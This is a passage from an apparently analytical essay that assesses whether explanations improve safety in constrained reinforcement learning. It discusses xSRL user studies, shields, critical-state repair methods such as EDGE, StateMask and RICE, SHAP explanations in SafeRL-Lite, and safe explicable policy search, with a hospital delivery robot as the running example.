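Guessing would give about 15 correct choices. With 30 people, the 95% confidence intervals for the AdvExRL column are wide, at 25% to 58% for the estimates, 66% to 93% for the plain graph and 52% to 83% for xSRL. The plain graph therefore probably helped more than the estimates alone in this case, but the study is too small to show whether it was better or worse than xSRL. Telling 83% from 70% with 80% power would take about 155 people in each group. Groups of 30 can reliably detect only very large differences, such as 60% against 90%.

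Across all three safety methods, 76 of 90 people chose correctly with the plain graph and 73 of 90 with xSRL, which adds estimates of risk to the graph. The estimates had no visible benefit for the decision a deployer would care about most.

### Whether the explanation repaired the agent

The main argument that explanation produces safety comes from a test in which Shefin and colleagues attacked an agent and then repaired it:

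1. They ran the original agent for 500 episodes and drew its graph.
2. They used the graph to find states in which the agent's actions had a high estimated cost.
3. They ran it for another 500 episodes and forced it to take harmful actions in some of those states.
4. They drew a second graph and compared it with the first.
5. They added a shield. Whenever the estimated cost of the agent's chosen action was above a limit, a separate safety policy chose the action instead.

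Safety here means the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. At an attack rate of 50%, the original agent's safety fell by about 72%. Safety fell less for the protected agents, and least for AdvExRL.

The explanation located the risky states, but the shield and the safety policy reduced the violations. Neither uses the explanation graph. The shield compares one number with a limit, which the designer sets by testing how sensitive the results are to it. Agents repaired in the same way, without anyone looking at a graph, would have the same number of violations. All three safety methods also appeared in papers about safety before xSRL.

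The shield reuses the cost estimate that Shefin and colleagues trained for the explanation. This is convenient, but the shield would work equally well if no person ever saw the estimate. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate future cost to train the policy. If such an estimate counts as an explanation, nearly every constrained agent is explainable and the hypothesis is no longer interesting.

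A graph might still help by showing a developer that an agent needs repair, or which repair to choose. Testing this would require giving two groups of developers the same faulty agent, tools and time, and showing the graph to only one group. The researcher would then compare how often the repaired agents violate constraints under attacks that neither group had seen. If 20% of developers fixed the fault without the graph and 50% with it, about 40 developers per group would be enough to detect the difference.

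AdvExRL may also have had an advantage in these tests. Its safety policy learned to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that causes violations, and the attack used an existing adversary from the same earlier work. TCRL and its rivals likewise did best against the disturbances they had trained on, so an attack from another source would have been a fairer test.

### Repairs that do use explanations

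In some other methods, a program uses the explanation directly to change the agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes several that identify the moments in an episode that most affect its result:

- **EDGE** (2021) finds the decisive moments in episodes that the agent lost and tries random actions there. If an action turns a loss into a win, the method stores it in a table, and the agent uses it when the same state occurs again.
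- **StateMask** (2023) trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones as often as possible without changing the final reward. The moments that it leaves alone are the critical ones, and the agent then resumes training from those states.
- **RICE** (2024) mixes the critical states with ordinary starting states.

RICE mixes critical states with the default starting states because agents that practise only from critical states can easily overfit. For example, if the delivery robot practised only in crowded corridors during visiting hours, it might forget how to use the short corridor when it was quiet, even if the explanation had correctly identified the crowded corridors as critical.

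These methods come closer to the comparison that xSRL lacks. The RICE experiments kept the repair the same, varied the explanation method that chose the critical states, and compared the agents' performance afterwards. Any consistent difference should then come from the explanation. Such a comparison also has to include states picked at random to show that explanations help at all, because practising from varied starting points could improve an agent by itself. *RICE* (2024) reports that its method improves task performance more than existing repair methods do. But an agent that earns more reward after a repair may also incur more cost, as the tempting policies in the corridor problem do, so the experiments would have to measure cost separately to show whether the repair helps with a constraint.

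Explanations have also helped to defend an agent against a deceptive opponent. In a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass, an opponent can pretend to fall over, and seeing this causes the agent to make mistakes. Researchers used the explanation method EDGE to compare lost and won episodes and find when these mistakes happened, then hid the opponent from the agent at those moments. The agent won significantly more often. This is reasonable evidence that explanations can help make an agent more robust to a known trick, although the test again measured winning rather than keeping to a limit.

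People can sometimes correct an agent without an explanation of why it failed. The survey describes a 2022 method in which people, who don't have to be experts, point out what an agent should have done when it failed, or what it should never do, and the agent trains again with their corrections. A study of explanations could use such people as its control group, since they see the failures but not the reasons for them.

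The same information can help an attacker. According to the survey, an attacker who forces an agent to act badly in only 10% of time steps can substantially reduce its reward by picking the critical ones, and more faithful explanations lead to more damaging attacks. A published map of the places where the hospital's robot runs the highest risk could help a vandal decide where to tamper with a sensor, as well as helping an engineer add protection.

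### Explanations that settle as violations fall

*SafeRL-Lite* claims a "synergy" between safety and interpretability based on a single task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The set-up limits the cart's speed to 0.5 in either direction, and a wrapper around the environment replaces any action that breaks the limit with the one that breaks it least. Violations fell over 200 training episodes, and by episode 150 the agent consistently chose safe actions. The explanations fluctuated at first and then settled.

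The explanations can't have caused the fall in violations, because they don't feed into training. A user who switched them off would get the same agent. The library also lets users turn on safety and explanation independently, which suggests that neither property depends on the other.

The explanations also reveal little about the constraint. They use SHAP values, which measure how much each part of the observation contributes to the agent's estimate of future reward, averaged over all combinations of the other parts:

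| Part of the observation | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Pole angle | 0.416 |
| Pole speed | 0.312 |
| Cart speed | 0.192 |
| Cart position | 0.065 |

The constraint limits the cart's speed, which ranks only third in the table, understandably, because the agent's main task is to keep the pole up. But the table doesn't show whether the agent has learned the speed limit. It would help to train a second agent without the limit and check whether cart speed affects its decisions less.

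The SHAP values describe the agent's network, but the wrapper may replace the action that the network selects. When that happens, the explanation accounts for an action that the agent didn't take. Rieder and colleagues, by contrast, explain what the shield blocks but not what the policy would select. Someone investigating a collision would need both accounts and a record of which component determined the final action.

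### Doing what people expect

A designer can also make an agent easier to understand by changing its behaviour to match what people expect. Researchers call such behaviour explicable. It can still be dangerous, because people may not know about every hazard.

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, therefore place limits on it. Their method solves

maximise V_u(π) over all policies π, subject to V_r(π) ≥ d₀ and V_c(π) ≤ κ,

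where V_u scores how well the agent's behaviour matches a user's expectations, and d₀ is the lowest acceptable task reward. Earlier methods added the score for expected behaviour to the task reward with a weight, which is hard to choose for the same reason that a penalty per bump is. A minimum reward and a maximum cost have a clearer meaning.

Suppose a nurse expects the delivery robot always to take the short corridor because it is quicker. Doing so would cause 0.5 bumps per delivery. With the usual budget of 0.08, the robot can take the short corridor only when crowding is below 0.4, so it does what the nurse expects on 40% of deliveries.

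Another nurse might expect the robot to be cautious and always take the long corridor. Doing so would prevent all bumps but reduce the reward to 6. If the hospital required a reward of at least 7, the best compromise would be to take the short corridor only when crowding is below 0.25. The robot would then match the nurse's expectation 75% of the time and cause 0.031 bumps on average, well within budget. Whether behaving as a person expects makes a constraint easier to keep therefore depends on what that person expects.

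Hanni and colleagues tested a harmful case in a simulated task where a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or hitting vases. They assumed the user knew about the vases but not the hazardous areas. When trained only to meet the user's expectations, the robot avoided the vases but drove through the hazardous areas. A method that combined expectations with task reward incurred even more safety cost, partly because the robot sometimes wandered without reaching the goal. With both limits in place, the robot curved around the hazards, stayed well clear of the vases, and earned almost as much task reward as a robot trained only for the task. These results are averages over three runs.

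In a second task, the assumed user expected the robot to press two buttons before going to the goal. This time every method had a safety constraint. A robot trained only on the user's expectations pressed both buttons but did badly at its own task, while one trained only on the task pressed neither. In the example path that Hanni and colleagues show, the robot with both limits pressed one button on the way.

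Another experiment used a real robot arm to help set a table. The user expected the arm to put a cup close to him, but a glass, represented by a plastic bottle, was in the way. When the arm followed only this expectation, it knocked the bottle over. With the limits on cost and task reward, it first pushed the bottle gently aside and then put the cup where the user wanted it.

In all of these tests, Hanni and colleagues wrote the user's expectations themselves, so the results don't show that real people found the robots easier to predict. Real expectations would also change as people watched the robot or learned its rule. The first nurse could predict every delivery after hearing "short corridor when crowding is below 0.4" and seeing the sensor's reading, without the robot having to cause any extra bumps. Explaining a safe policy avoids the risk of changing it to suit someone's mistaken expectations,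 provided the explanation is true and the person remembers it.
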